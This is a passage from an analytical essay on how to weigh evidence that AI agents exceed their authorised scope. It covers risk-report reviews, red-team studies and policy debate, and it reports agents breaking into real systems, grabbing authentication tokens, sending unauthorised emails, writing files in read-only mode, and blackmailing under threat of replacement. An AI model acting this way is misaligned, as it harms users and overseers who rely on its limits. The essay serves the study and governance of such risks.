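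The company also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the model had access to many internal messages and documents, took 24 minutes, and found the section an honest and broadly faithful account of what Anthropic believed. It criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. That criticism is useful because staff can check it, but the praise adds almost nothing on the main question, since a model with hidden misalignment would also have good reason to approve a report that found none.

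Outside reviewers have had access to varying amounts of evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Such a review can test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence Anthropic chose to present, but it cannot count as a second observation of the models.

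METR had much wider access when it examined another section, on the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's assessment used even narrower evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models by February 2026, so Anthropic judged their abilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Sixteen colleagues who use the same model on similar work probably provide fewer than 16 independent opinions.

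### One claim and every kind of evidence

Many of the events in these assessments bear on the claim that capable agents sometimes act outside their authorised scope in ordinary use. "Ordinary use" means that a person or company, including a developer's own staff, gives an agent real work without setting out to test it. An agent acts outside its scope if it does something its user or operator has not permitted, despite having the information to know this. "Sometimes" could mean only that such cases exist, or that they are common enough to matter to someone deploying an agent, and the evidence supports these two readings to very different degrees.

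News-based incident databases add little to a risk assessment. They collect harms, so they are likely to miss an agent that exceeds its permissions without hurting anyone. Some of their entries also repeat evidence from the other sources. An assessor can use them to find cases, but should then check the original sources behind the news articles.

Investigations of single incidents add detail and certainty about what agents can do. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents wrote that they lacked permission and went ahead anyway. But that attack happened during a test, as did the four break-ins by Claude models. The Claude cases are also harder to classify, because Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believed this broke into a real system while doing what it thought was its task. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in thezvi's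 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later walked this back. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real targets, but not why at least one carried on after recognising that its task was impossible.

Red-team findings mostly help by showing which conditions matter. The blackmail study showed that a threat of replacement could bring out behaviour that was otherwise almost absent, and the UK AI Security Institute suspected that near-impossible tasks had encouraged the unauthorised actions in its 122 runs. Office workers also give agents impossible tasks, because a file is missing or a password is wrong. The tests therefore make the claim about ordinary use more probable, but they do not show how often office agents react as the tested ones did.

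Developers' records of real work are more direct evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic describing Claude Opus 4.6's "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage", meaning that the model sought credentials that gave it access to other systems. Anthropic also mentions rare unauthorised emails. Most of the 24 public cases in METR's list come from real use as well. The companies admitting to these incidents would prefer their agents to look reliable, and they have the logs to check what happened.

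Users' accounts come from different people looking at different products. The collection by Shaffer Shane and colleagues contains 698 incidents, most with only moderate support. Even if only one in 50 were a genuine case of an agent exceeding its permissions, there would be about 14 such cases. A few reports also contain something close to an admission, such as one in which Codex acknowledged its read-only mode before writing a file.

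Fiction contains no observations of how AI systems behave. A story about a disobedient computer may have helped to shape a model through its training data, but it is not evidence that the model disobeys, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave.

Together, the developers' records and the users' accounts establish that such cases exist. The records and accounts have largely separate origins, and they could all be false only through an unlikely combination of forged posts and false confessions. In GRADE terms, certainty is high for this reading of the claim.

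METR, Anthropic and the UK institute also all describe agents that overstep to complete a difficult task, and none reports an agent in real use that was pursuing lasting power. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's list draws on Anthropic's documents and all three organisations have spent much of their effort on difficult technical tasks, so they had more opportunity to see this kind of overreach than other kinds.

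How often the behaviour happens is unknown. Agents do so much work that a rate of once in 1,000 tasks and a rate of once in 1,000,000 could both produce a few dozen published cases, so those cases hardly help to tell the two rates apart. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts does not establish the rate either, because it looked for signs of internet access, and the sets the company names include red-team work, other evaluations and training environments. The search did find the four known cases again, but a search that misses about half of such cases could still find all four, and the people who designed it knew what those four looked like.

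Certainty about the rate is therefore very low. To estimate it better, a developer would have to draw a random sample of real agent tasks, have people check them against what the user had permitted, and publish both the number of tasks checked and the number of violations. Someone would also have to decide how to treat vague permissions, since "fix the website" may or may not include changing the payment page.

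### When weak evidence is enough to act on

A company or government may have to decide what to do before anyone has measured the rate. In medicine, a GRADE panel rates its certainty in the evidence and then separately decides how strongly to recommend a treatment. It can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence if the danger is grave enough. One of GRADE's examples is a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who has bleeding in the brain. The evidence that vitamin K limits the bleeding is of low certainty, but panels still strongly recommend it because the patient may die and the treatment carries little risk.

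The same reasoning works with numbers. A precaution is worth its cost if

probability of the harm × size of the harm × share that the precaution prevents > cost of the precaution

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent might cause $400 million of damage. A permission system that costs $1 million and would prevent half of the damage is worth having if the probability of the harm is above 0.5%. Keeping the agent off the market would prevent all of the damage but cost $100 million, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 25%. Someone who puts the probability at 2% should therefore pay for the permission system and release the agent. The evidence can justify the first measure without being exaggerated, but it does not automatically justify the second.

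This calculation becomes unreliable when the possible harm is enormous. If the harm is human extinction, even a probability of one in a billion can seem to justify almost any expense, and the assessor may have no evidence for choosing one in a billion over one in a trillion. Precautions can also fail or do harm, and an ineffective rule may be hard to abolish once a government has built an institution around it.

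These drawbacks are the main argument for waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Capabilities change quickly and evidence about risks arrives slowly, so the evidence may never catch up, even if governments wait.

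In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding, rather than hype, should guide policy. They also want policy to speed up the production of evidence instead of waiting for it, for instance by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harms after release, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

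Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more suspicious of the demand for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they accept that evidence is irreplaceable but argue that a very high standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Diffuse or hard-to-measure harms produce less data than sudden accidents, and unprecedented harms produce none. Like Gupta and colleagues, they point to the delays in regulating tobacco and fossil fuels. They propose 15 goals for regulators to make risks easier to identify, study and debate.

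The two papers therefore largely agree on what to do first. Both favour measures that produce evidence, which are easy to defend when belief in the danger is weak because they are useful whether or not the danger is real. If agents rarely overstep, published records from real use will show it. The papers still disagree about measures that are expensive even if the fear proves unfounded, such as stopping a release. Bommasani and colleagues' emphasis on scientific understanding suggests requiring strong evidence of danger before taking such a step, but Casper and colleagues' argument suggests that this standard may be unfair when the developer controls most of the evidence.

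The outcome of a risk assessment depends partly on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had. In METR's dispute with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, both considered the risk low, but a precaution would apply if "plausibly crossed" were enough to trigger it and not if Anthropic had to be convinced first.

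It is reasonable to put more of the burden of proof on the party that holds the records, since it can meet that burden most easily. Anthropic had assured Congress that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in the Claude break-ins. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objects that nobody outside the company can evaluate this assurance while the company withholds the logs. The assurance may be true, but a regulator has less reason to give a company the benefit of the doubt when it could release evidence that would settle a question and chooses not to, unless it has a good reason for secrecy.

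The existing evidence on agents that exceed their scope justifies narrow permissions, human approval for actions that are hard to undo, and logs that the agent cannot alter. These measures are a small burden compared with the harm from a serious break-in, and they make sense at almost any plausible rate of overreach. A general ban on agents in offices would need evidence about how often agents exceed their scope and how much damage they do, which nobody has published. A regulator could adopt a measure between these extremes for a limited period and state in advance which findings would lead it to tighten or lift the measure.
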